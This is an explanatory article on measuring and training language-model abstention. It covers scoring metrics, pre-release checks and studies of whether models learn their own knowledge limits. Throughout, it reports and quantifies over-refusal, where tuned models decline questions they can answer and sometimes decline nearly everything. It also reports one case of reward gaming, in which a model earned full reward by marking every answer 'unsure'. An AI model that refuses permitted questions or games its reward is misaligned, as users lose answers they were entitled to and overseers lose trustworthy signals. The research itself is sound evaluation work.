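The "answered" column has to be split into right and wrong answers. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) does this but has no category for unknown questions that the trained model gets right. Cheng's model answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly, but questions that the original model had known and the trained model answered made up only about 26% of the test, so nearly 3% must have been unknown questions that it got right. Some of those may be questions the original model got right nine times in ten, just short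 of the cut-off. A developer should give them their own cell and count them as right answers.

Two scores summarise the table. For abstention, precision is the share of the declined questions that were unknown (46 of 65, or 71%), and recall is the share of the unknown questions that the model declined (46 of 55, or 84%). The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

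The F1 score for refusal is 77% here. A model that declined every question would have a precision of 55%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 71%, which is only slightly worse. The F1 score for answering is based on right answers to known questions, so the same model would get zero on it. An and Xu therefore take the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores.

An and Xu's tests show why both the abstention score and the answering score are needed. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with R-Tuning on ParaRel and tested it on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The tuned model scored 84.5 for abstention, above the 80.1 for their own method, but only 25.1 for answering. It answered 4.5% of the questions correctly, down from 27.6% before tuning.

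### Accuracy on the questions the model answers

A simpler measure is the share of the model's answers that are right, excluding refusals. This reflects what a user sees when the model answers, but a model can score 100% by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, give an example that comes close to blanket refusal. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on replies that said "I don't know" for the questions it was unsure of. On Natural Questions, the tuned model was right on 9.3% of the questions, wrong on 3.3%, and declined 87.4%, so about 74% of the answers it gave were right. The original model, with a prompt that allowed it to abstain, got 34% of its answers right. Tuning more than doubled the share of given answers that were right, but the model gave fewer than half as many right answers as before.

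The measure is still useful if the developer reports it with *coverage*, the share of questions the model answers. Here coverage fell from 67.5% to 12.6%.

### Rely

*Rejection Improves Reliability* combines the outcomes into a single score, Rely. If *T* is the share of right answers, *U* the share of abstentions and *F* the share of wrong answers, then

$$\text{Rely} = (1-U)(1-F) + U \times T$$

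For the tuned Qwen model, Rely is 0.126 × 0.967 + 0.874 × 0.093, or about 0.20. The original model with the prompt scores 0.45, so Rely reflects the damage that doesn't show up in accuracy on answered questions.

The three shares add up to one, so the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Rely} = T + U(1-U)$$

Right answers count in full toward the score, and abstentions add a bonus that grows until the model declines half the questions and then shrinks. If a model already declines more than half, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" lowers its score.

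Rely can score a model higher for answering wrongly than for declining, as Zhu and colleagues illustrate with two invented models. One gets 30% right and 20% wrong and declines half, which scores 0.55. The other also gets 30% right but only 15% wrong, and scores slightly less, 0.548. The problem is worse on a hard test. A model that knows the answers to 10% of the questions scores 0.19 if it answers only those and declines the rest, but 0.35 if it also guesses wrongly on another 40%. An and Xu also criticise Rely because it can encourage made-up answers.

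Rely is also too lenient when a model declines few questions. A model that gets 70% right and 30% wrong scores 0.70. If it then declines a seventh of the questions it had been getting right, its score falls only to 0.69. A model that refuses nearly everything will get a low score, but Rely can miss moderate over-refusal.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues propose a score that compares the trained model with the model it started from. They plot each model as a point, with its share of right answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other. The score depends on the area of the triangle formed by the two points and the origin. Let $C_0$ and $W_0$ be the original model's shares of right and wrong answers, and $C_1$ and $W_1$ the trained model's. The Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) is the cross product of the two points, divided by the value it would take if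 the trained model got everything right:

$$\text{THS} = \frac{C_1 W_0 - W_1 C_0}{W_0} = C_1 - W_1 \times \frac{C_0}{W_0}$$

The original LLaMA3-8B-Instruct got 66.8% of the MMLU questions right and 33.1% wrong, about two right answers for each wrong one. Zhu and colleagues then tuned it with the plain method, which splits questions by correctness alone. The tuned model got 63.9% right and 21.6% wrong, and it declined the remaining 14.5%:

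$$63.9 - 21.6 \times \frac{66.8}{33.1} = 63.9 - 43.6 = 20.3$$

(They report 20.4, presumably from unrounded figures.)

The 43.6 is the share of right answers the original model would have kept if it had declined questions at random until its wrong answers fell to 21.6%. Random refusals remove right and wrong answers in proportion, so a score of about 20 means the tuned model kept about 20 points more right answers than random refusal would have. A model scores zero if it declines at random or declines everything, and below zero if it tends to decline the questions it would have got right.

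The weakness of THS is that its penalty for a wrong answer depends on the original model's accuracy, not on how much harm the error does. Each wrong answer cancels $C_0/W_0$ right answers. This ratio is about 2 for LLaMA3 on MMLU but only 0.4 for LLaMA2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions, where the model got 29.3% right and 70.7% wrong. Scores for different models or datasets therefore aren't comparable.

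A developer may also prefer the model with the lower THS. Zhu and colleagues' method, which also filters examples by certainty and by how training changes the model's answers, got 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong on MMLU. Its THS was 34.0, compared with 20.4 for the plain method. But if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, Zhu and colleagues' method scores higher than the plain method only when *c* is above about 0.9. When *c* is below about 0.25, the untuned model scores higher than the plainly tuned one. The shares of right and wrong answers should always appear beside the THS, so that readers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

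### Whether the model declines the right questions

A developer can change how often a model declines by changing a line in the prompt, and this also changes most of these scores. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a Refusal Index, which is meant to stay the same when only the model's general caution changes. It measures an ability they call *knowledge-aware refusal*.

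The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors, and negative if the model tends to decline easier questions.

A single reply doesn't show either probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index with a two-pass test:

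1. The developer asks every question with a prompt that allows the model to decline.
2. The developer asks the declined questions again with a prompt that requires an answer, and grades the answers.
3. Each question is now either declined or answered in the first pass, and either right or wrong once the model has given an answer. The developer counts the questions in each of the four combinations.
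4. A statistical model fits the four counts. It treats refusing and erring as the results of two hidden scores passing a threshold, and assumes that the scores have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The index is $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$, using the ρ that fits best.

Suppose a model declines 300 of 1,000 questions. When it is made to answer those 300, it gets 240 wrong. It gets 280 of the other 700 wrong. The error rate is 80% on the declined questions and 40% on the rest, which gives a ρ of about 0.59 and an index of about 0.57. If the error rate were the same in both groups, the index would be 0.

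Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, so this evidence isn't limited to small open models. In one experiment, they varied how cautious the prompts were to change how often five open models declined SimpleQA questions. Between the least and most cautious runs, accuracy on answered questions rose by an average of 0.49 on a normalised scale, and an F-score that combines accuracy with coverage fell by 0.54. The Refusal Index changed by only 0.07 on average, but increases and decreases partly cancelled out, and for Gemma-3-12B the index rose by 0.42.

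The index can't detect blanket refusal. A model that declines 95% of the questions can have a high index if the few it answers are the ones it knows best, and the index is undefined for a model that declines all of them. A tuned model may also keep declining in the second pass, even when the prompt requires an answer. Developers should report the index together with the shares of right, wrong and declined questions.

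### How much tuned models over-refuse

Zhu and colleagues cite Cheng's results for Llama-2-7b-chat as evidence that plain correctness-based tuning causes over-refusal. Accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The true TriviaQA loss may be larger, because 45.05% matches the share of questions that the original model got right ten times out of ten. Zhu and colleagues measured 54.0% for the same model with one greedy answer per question.

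The losses can be much larger when the test differs from the training data. Gao and colleagues tuned their models on Natural Questions and also tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The "before" column shows the original model with a prompt that allowed it to abstain, and the "after" column shows the R-Tuning baseline. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Right before | Right after | Declined after | Right after, of those answered |
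|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 | 9.3 | 87.4 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 | 24.8 | 56.8 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 | 52.6 | 45.0 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 | 10.3 | 87.8 | 84 |

Llama got 81.7% of the ARC questions right before tuning but answered only 12.2% of them afterward, so it must have declined at least 85% of the questions it had been getting right. This is blanket refusal, and a developer who tested the model only on Natural Questions would have missed it. ARC was much easier than Natural Questions for both models, so difficulty doesn't explain the refusals.

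These figures are weak evidence about R-Tuning as Zhang and colleagues designed it. The baseline in *KARL* samples several answers to each question and replaces the reply to uncertain questions with "I don't know", whereas Zhang's main version kept the right answer and only added an expression of doubt. Gao and colleagues were also comparing the baseline with their own method, so they had less reason to look for its best settings.

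An and Xu found the same weakness on new subjects when they tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel. The model's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on ParaRel, but from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA and from 65.3% to 14.6% on a set of science exam questions.

The most recent comparison, *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), includes many models without abstention tuning. It uses the update history of the video game Minecraft, with 700 questions that the game's wiki could answer as it stood on 31 March 2025 and 300 about features the wiki documented later. The models could search only the older pages, so the right response to the 300 later questions is to say that the information is missing.

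Three models that developers had tuned to abstain correctly abstained more often than the models they were tuned from, and attempted fewer answerable questions. For Trust-Align 3B, correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

To see whether this was a good trade, Thakur and colleagues plotted the tuned models alongside 27 others, some of them with reasoning switched on and off. They drew a frontier through the highest rate of correct abstention among those 27 at each level of willingness to answer. The three tuned models were on or near that frontier, but not beyond it. Tuning had made them more cautious, but no better overall than the best of the others at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

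None of this tests model-specific labels directly. Abstain-R1, one of the three, took its labels from the question, and Trust-Align comes from work on answering only from supplied documents. No model whose training text ends before the update can answer the 300 unanswerable questions. The results do show that a developer who looks only at the unanswerable questions can easily mistake extra caution for better judgement.

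### Why a model ends up refusing almost everything

Blanket refusal is partly caused by the proportion of "I don't know" replies in the training data, but the same proportion can have very different effects. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every ordinary answer in all their refusal tuning. With the plain method, LLaMA3-8B declined 14.5% of MMLU questions but 41.4% of TriviaQA questions, where its correct answers fell from 66.8% to 45.4%. The two training runs also differed in size and in how many parameters they adjusted, which could help explain the gap.

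Another cause is that the same reply fits every hard question. The training set may contain thousands of copies of "I don't know" but only one or two of each right answer, so fine-tuning quickly makes "I don't know" likely. Suppose that, for the Han Solo question, the tuned model gives "I don't know" a probability of 30% and *Solo* 25%, and divides the other 45% among a dozen other film titles. The film titles have a combined probability of 70%, but greedy decoding will always pick "I don't know" because no single title is as likely.

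The same thing will happen on any question where the model's guesses are scattered, including many that it would usually get right if it had to answer. A developer can check for this by sampling ten replies per question as well as taking the greedy one. If the refusal rate is much higher among the greedy replies than among the samples, much of the over-refusal comes from decoding.

Gao and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning makes models memorise patterns of refusal instead of learning where their knowledge ends. This fits their results on new subjects, though they don't test the explanation separately. Reinforcement learning can also lead to blanket refusal. An and Xu trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow each answer with "sure" or "unsure", and rewarded it when that word matched how often its sampled answers agreed. When they removed the extra reward for right answers, the model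 abstained on almost every question. It could earn the full reward by giving answers that disagreed and marking them all "unsure".

Static conflicts between similar questions, and dynamic conflicts that appear as training changes what the model can answer, can add more refusals.

The order of training also matters when developers tune a model both to decline questions it can't answer and to refuse dangerous requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tried both orders on three models. They used Zhu and colleagues' method for the knowledge tuning, and for the safety tuning they used data meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests but answer harmless ones that sound similar. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions each model got right and the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests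 it refused.

| Model | TriviaQA right: untuned | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge | Harmless requests refused: untuned | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.1 | 57.5 | 42.2 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 18.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.2 | 67.5 | 43.6 | 82.8 | 32.4 | 84.2 |

When knowledge tuning came before safety tuning, the models kept most of their right answers and refused fewer harmless requests than before. In the reverse order, they refused most of the harmless requests, and Llama and Gemma lost about a third of their right answers. When Son and colleagues mixed the two datasets in a single run, all three models gave fewer right answers on TriviaQA than with either order.

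Son and colleagues suggest this may happen because safety tuning strengthens a general tendency to refuse, which later knowledge tuning extends to ordinary questions. They measured how each model's internal activations change between a question it should refuse and a nearly identical one it should answer. The change was similar for safety refusals and knowledge refusals, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained to spot safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

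Some of the effect has a simpler explanation. Knowledge tuning alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 26.4% to 59.6%. The safety data trains models to answer such requests, so it could reverse this increase if used last but not if used first. This doesn't explain why Llama got fewer TriviaQA questions right with safety tuning first than with knowledge tuning alone (42.2% against 51.6%).

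### Checks before release

1. Before training, record the original model's right and wrong answers on every test set. Do this with and without a line in the prompt that allows it to abstain.

2. Ask the trained model the questions that the original got right ten times out of ten. Almost any refusal here is an over-refusal, since there was hardly any doubt for the model to express.

3. Report the shares of right, wrong and declined questions on at least one subject and one question format that were not in the training data.

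4. Ask the declined questions again and require an answer, as in the two-pass test. If the model gets these right about as often as the ones it chose to answer, its refusals have little to do with what it knows.

5. Read a sample of the replies to see whether the grader has sorted them properly. Gao and colleagues first search each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and send only the rest to a judge model. When a judge handled all the replies, training produced vague ones that could pass as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as uncertain if they didn't. Phrase matching makes mistakes too. One reply in their examples says that a chicken population "would likely increase" and adds that the model doesn't know the exact outcome, which counts as an abstention even though it gives an answer.

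6. Keep denials apart from abstentions. Thakur and colleagues asked about copper horse armor, a recent addition to Minecraft, and Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed. A grader that counts this as "I don't know" will overestimate how well the model recognises missing knowledge.

7. Test abilities that the tuning wasn't meant to change. In the experiments by Son and colleagues, knowledge tuning alone cut Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.5% to 42.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 62.6% to 37.5%.

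8. Compare the trained model with simpler ways of getting abstentions, including a prompt and a confidence threshold.

### Comparing with a prompt and a threshold

On kinds of question that weren't in the tuning data, a prompt that allows the original model to abstain can work better than tuning. On TriviaQA, LLaMA3-8B scored a THS of 12.0 with the prompt and 18.8 after the plain correctness-based tuning by Zhu and colleagues. On Natural Questions, which they didn't train on, the model scored 5.0 with the prompt and −0.1 after the plain tuning, no better than declining at random. Their improved method scored 0.4 on Natural Questions.

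A stronger baseline leaves the model unchanged and hides its low-confidence answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) tests this on Qwen3-14B. The original model answers each question. A program then asks it whether the answer is correct and compares the scores it gives to "True" and "False". These raw scores tend to be overconfident, so Terven and colleagues used 500 graded questions to convert them into realistic probabilities. The user sees the answer only if the probability is above a threshold τ.

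They scored every system with the same rule. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and declining earns 0. Averaged over all the questions, this is

$$\text{score} = \text{coverage} \times (\text{share of answers that are right} - \tau)$$

A system earns points only if its answers are right more often than the threshold requires, and a system that declines everything scores zero.

The alternatives to the threshold were four versions of reinforcement learning, which trained the model itself to answer or abstain, and a *selector*, a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 of the original's graded answers to judge its answers. The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and, for the trained systems, also over three training runs. Scores are points per 100 questions.

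| System | TriviaQA answered | Wrong, of those answered | TriviaQA score | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Untrained model, calibrated threshold | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Best of the four reinforcement learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |
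| Declining every question | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the calibrated threshold did better than every version of reinforcement learning, and the selector did better still. Terven and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between the threshold and reinforcement learning was statistically significant, and the reinforcement learning results varied a lot between runs. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took about 24 hours in total on one machine, so the threshold was also much quicker to set up, but the threshold needs an extra scoring step after every answer.

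On Natural Questions, every system did worse than declining everything. The program had learned on TriviaQA how to convert scores into probabilities, and the conversion was unreliable on the new questions. Terven and colleagues graded by exact matching, which made the results look worse than they were. When they reviewed 150 replies by hand, they found 40 right answers that the grader had marked wrong. After they corrected those labels, the selector's score on Natural Questions was −0.4, too close to zero to tell whether it was worth using there.

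A threshold can also cause blanket refusal. At τ = 0.85, the calibrated filter let through answers to two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Both were right, so its accuracy on answered questions was 100%.

The trained models in this study learned through reinforcement learning from an untuned start, without fixed "known" and "unknown" labels, so the comparison doesn't show that refusal-aware tuning would do worse than a threshold. But both methods need graded answers from the original model, so a developer who has already probed the model can test a threshold with little extra work.

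## Checking that the model has learned its own limits

A tuned model can do well on all the usual scores without learning anything about itself, just by learning which questions are hard for language models in general. This is possible because models with different pre-training fail on many of the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and found that, on average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

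Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions. Both know the same 400, and neither knows another 400. If A answered exactly the questions that B knows and declined the rest, it would make the right choice 80% of the time. The Llama-2-7b-chat that Cheng and colleagues tuned on its own labels made the right choice on about 72% of TriviaQA questions, so that score alone can't show that the model was using anything specific to itself.

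### Two explanations and a test between them

One explanation, *own limits*, is that fine-tuning ties "I don't know" to something inside the model that indicates whether it can recall the answer. The other, *general difficulty*, is that it ties the phrase to features that any model could pick up from the question, such as an obscure name or a request for an exact date. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) raise the concern in a footnote in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

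The wording of the Han Solo question doesn't show whether a model's pre-training text included the film. If models A and B have learned only which questions are generally difficult, they will therefore treat this one the same way, even though A knows the title and B doesn't.

| Test | Own limits predicts | General difficulty predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask two tuned models a question that only one of them knew | That one answers and the other declines | Both do the same thing |
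| Fine-tune two equally able models on A's labels | A learns them better than B | Both learn them equally well |
| Fine-tune A on B's labels, with the same number of refusals | A gets worse at separating its own known and unknown questions | Little changes |

The full experiment combines all three tests. A developer probes two models on the same questions, builds one training set from each model's labels, and drops examples until both sets have the same share of refusals. The developer then fine-tunes each model on each set, which gives four tuned models, and compares them on the questions where the original models' labels differed. The comparison uses only those questions because the two explanations lead to the same predictions for nearly all the others.

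### The label swap, corrected for caution

Cheng and colleagues ran part of this experiment by tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from Mistral and Baichuan. Their raw results don't separate the extra caution caused by those labels from any loss in the model's ability to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

Comparing the odds of refusal is a rough way to tell whether a model has learned its limits or only become more cautious. With its own labels, Llama refused 84.1% of the unknown questions (odds of 5.3 to 1) and 42.7% of the known ones (0.75 to 1), so the odds were 7.1 times as high for unknown questions. This ratio wouldn't change if a label set only made the model more cautious, multiplying the odds of refusal by the same factor on every question. The truthful rate in the table is the share of right answers plus justified refusals.

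| Model that supplied the labels | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Truthful rate | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 42.7% | 84.1% | 74.8% | 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.4% | 92.2% | 69.0% | 7.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 80.7% | 96.6% | 61.9% | 6.7 |

The truthful rate fell by up to 13 points, but the ratio barely changed. If we instead assume that the model refuses whenever a normally distributed hidden score passes a threshold, the same figures give AUROCs of 0.80 with Llama's own labels, 0.79 with the Mistral labels and 0.75 with the Baichuan labels. Under this assumption, the Baichuan labels worked somewhat less well than Llama's own, but the Mistral labels were almost as good.

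Cheng and colleagues' results show that the proportion of refusals should suit the model. They are much weaker evidence that each label has to come from the model itself, although the paper concludes that a model needs its own labels to learn to refuse what it doesn't know. However, both corrections are based on a single pair of refusal rates per model, so a small loss of discrimination could easily go undetected.

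### Two models with different pre-training

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested whether a language model had learned its own limits. They added a small output to the model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and repeated the question so that the share of "I know" labels matched the share of correct answers. Yang and colleagues later mixed their replies in the same way.

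They did this for two models with 12 billion parameters and the same design, which they call A and B. These are not the models A and B from the Han Solo example. Model A was pre-trained on four repetitions of a high-quality text collection, and model B on one copy of that collection mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. In the TriviaQA test, A alone was right on 650 questions and B alone on 826.

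| Group of questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the group of questions it could answer itself. If both had learned a single scale of difficulty, they would have agreed on which group was easier, so P(IK) must contain something specific to the model. However, the average differences are only about six percentage points, even though one model could answer each of these questions and the other could not.

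Even those six points may not depend on internal signs of what the model knows. If A's labels show that it is bad at, say, sport, A can learn to give sport questions a low score without any internal sign of a missing fact. Another model could learn the same rule from A's labels. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model on each set of labels and used AUROC to measure how well each version ranked the questions.

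| | Learning A's labels | Learning B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B learned B's labels better than A did, by 0.026 in AUROC, but A had no advantage over B on A's labels. B may be the better learner, and averaging the two differences cancels that out. This leaves an advantage of 0.013 for learning one's own labels, which is very small beside an AUROC of 0.86. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging", though "mixed" seems more accurate.

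Some of their more striking results fit both explanations. A 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the figure to 78%. This shows that the score responds to the information available, but the article makes the question easier for every model.

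### How much of the difficulty is shared

Zhang and colleagues split their training questions by whether a LLaMA-type model answered them correctly. They then gave both sets to GPT-3.5, a different and much stronger model, and measured the entropy of its answers. They did this for three such models on each of five datasets. In 13 of the 15 cases, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions that the LLaMA-type model had got wrong.

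| Model that split the questions | ParaRel: got right | ParaRel: got wrong | MMLU: got right | MMLU: got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Zhang and colleagues present this as support for their method and conclude that the failed questions are "intrinsically more difficult". But it also supports the general-difficulty explanation, because a label that predicts the uncertainty of another company's model can't be wholly about LLaMA. The overlap looks small when the labelling model is weak. OpenLLaMA-3B was probably close to guessing on MMLU, so which questions it got right was mostly luck, and GPT-3.5 found those questions about as hard as the ones OpenLLaMA-3B got wrong.

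The averages don't show how many individual labels the models share, and GPT-3.5 can be consistently wrong. The comparison shows that shared difficulty explains some of the labels, but not how many it explains.

Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations at the end of the question or those of a different model given the same question. On the full test sets, using the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result at a larger scale. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B itself at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU questions were correct.

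Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models hides the effect. If two models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, a sign that one can recall the answer will also predict the other's success. They therefore tested the unchanged classifiers only on questions where the two models had opposite results. On factual questions, the classifier using the model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. The advantage emerged in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from a model retrieving its own memories. On mathematics problems there was no advantage, even when the two models had opposite results.

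This is the best evidence that a model's activations contain information about gaps in its own factual knowledge. But the 5% applies only to the fifth of factual questions on which the models differ, and the outcomes of those questions were also the hardest to predict.

The largest models may not use even this much when they state their confidence. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question without a supporting passage. On factual questions, a single scale of difficulty accounted for most of the variation in the yes/no replies, and the models differed mainly in where on that scale they switched from "yes" to "no".

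Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. When only one model claimed that it could answer a question, it was barely more likely than the other to be right, and the difference disappeared once they accounted for one model being better overall. They had not trained any of the models to abstain, so the result doesn't rule out that model-specific labels could teach models to recognize their limits. But developers can't assume that models have this ability without such training.

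### The default reply to unfamiliar questions

An experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, suggests what fine-tuning teaches in practice. When a model's parameters don't already connect a training question to its answer, the model can still reduce its training loss by learning what replies to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this a blind guess:

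$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target reply for question $x_i$, and *L* is the loss. *P* is the single distribution of replies, the same for every question, that best fits all the unfamiliar examples. The prediction is that the model will fall back on *P* whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

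An experiment with Llama 2 7B used two training sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second had the same familiar questions, but the right answers to its unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and those of the model trained on the second drifted towards half B and half C.

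The TriviaQA version is closer to refusal-aware tuning. Kang and colleagues asked the pre-trained model each question 12 times and used the number of wrong answers as the measure of unfamiliarity. They then compared three training sets:

- With the right answer for every question, the tuned model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly replied "I don't know" instead.
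- With the same number of "I don't know" replies, but not tied to familiarity, it refused at about the same rate however familiar the question was.

The last comparison keeps the number of refusals equal, a control that Cheng's swap lacks. It shows that the labels have to follow something the model can detect. It doesn't show whether the model is detecting its own memory or general difficulty, because Kang and colleagues measured familiarity on only one model, where the two are correlated.

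Reinforcement learning had the same effect. In both versions, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a random choice among four options loses only 1.75 on average. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained on those questions instead, because answering then pays off only if the model is right more than 60% of the time.

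Reward models also have a default response to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct, using data in which all the unfamiliar examples were correct. The models then tended to score any answer to an unfamiliar question as correct, so a developer who uses a reward model to teach abstention could end up rewarding invented answers.

Kang's account also leads to a prediction about training a model on another model's labels. In the earlier example, models A and B each know 500 of 1,000 questions. If A is trained on B's labels, 400 of the 500 questions unfamiliar to A are labelled "I don't know", so that becomes A's default for unfamiliar questions. Of the 500 familiar questions, 400 are labelled with an answer. If A does respond to its own familiarity with a question, it should learn roughly the right behaviour, even though a fifth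 of its labels are wrong.

This stops working when B knows much less than A. Suppose B knows only 200 questions, all of which A also knows. Then 300 of the 500 questions A knows are labeled "I don't know", and with greedy decoding A will tend to refuse most of the questions it knows. That resembles Llama's result with the Baichuan labels. If B knows much more than A, most of the questions A doesn't know are labeled with a specific answer, and A learns to make up answers.

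### Inside the model

A few studies in 2026 examined how a model arrives at an answer or an abstention. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At the point where a model is about to begin its reply, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know" into a set $\mathcal{A}$, put all others into $\mathcal{C}$, and took the difference between the best score in each:

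$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

The model leans towards answering if Δ is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative. The sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models were detecting much of the difference. Even so, Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

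A model's internal scores are sums of contributions from many components, so Nguyen and colleagues could search for the components that influence whether it answers or abstains. They put an adjustable gate on each component and checked which gates stayed open despite pressure to close, or stayed closed despite pressure to open. Typically about 5% of the components mattered. Those that pushed towards an answer acted in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

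A small classifier that used the activations of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ did, and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The models therefore had usable information that their replies didn't reflect. But even when Nguyen and colleagues amplified the late components a thousandfold, the models still answered about as many unanswerable questions as before.

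Son and colleagues found that safety and knowledge refusals change a model's activations in similar ways, and they measured how much of each change is shared. They scaled each change to length 1 and split it into a shared part and a part specific to that kind of refusal. At the layer where the two kinds agreed most, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. Signals specific to missing knowledge appeared mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues infer that the decision to refuse forms before the reason for it.

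If so, tuning on "I don't know" replies could easily strengthen the model's general tendency to refuse without making it better at recognizing what it knows. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which pushing a model's activations along the directions for different kinds of refusal gave much the same trade-off between refusals and over-refusals. It also points out a gap in Son's tests, which only added refusal directions to questions the model should answer.

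Ordinary instruction tuning may also teach a model to choose "Unknown" because the prompt offers it, even when the model can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that preference data mix such cases with ones where the model can't answer. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the probability of "Unknown" rose sharply in the later layers of the instruction-tuned version and less sharply in the base version.

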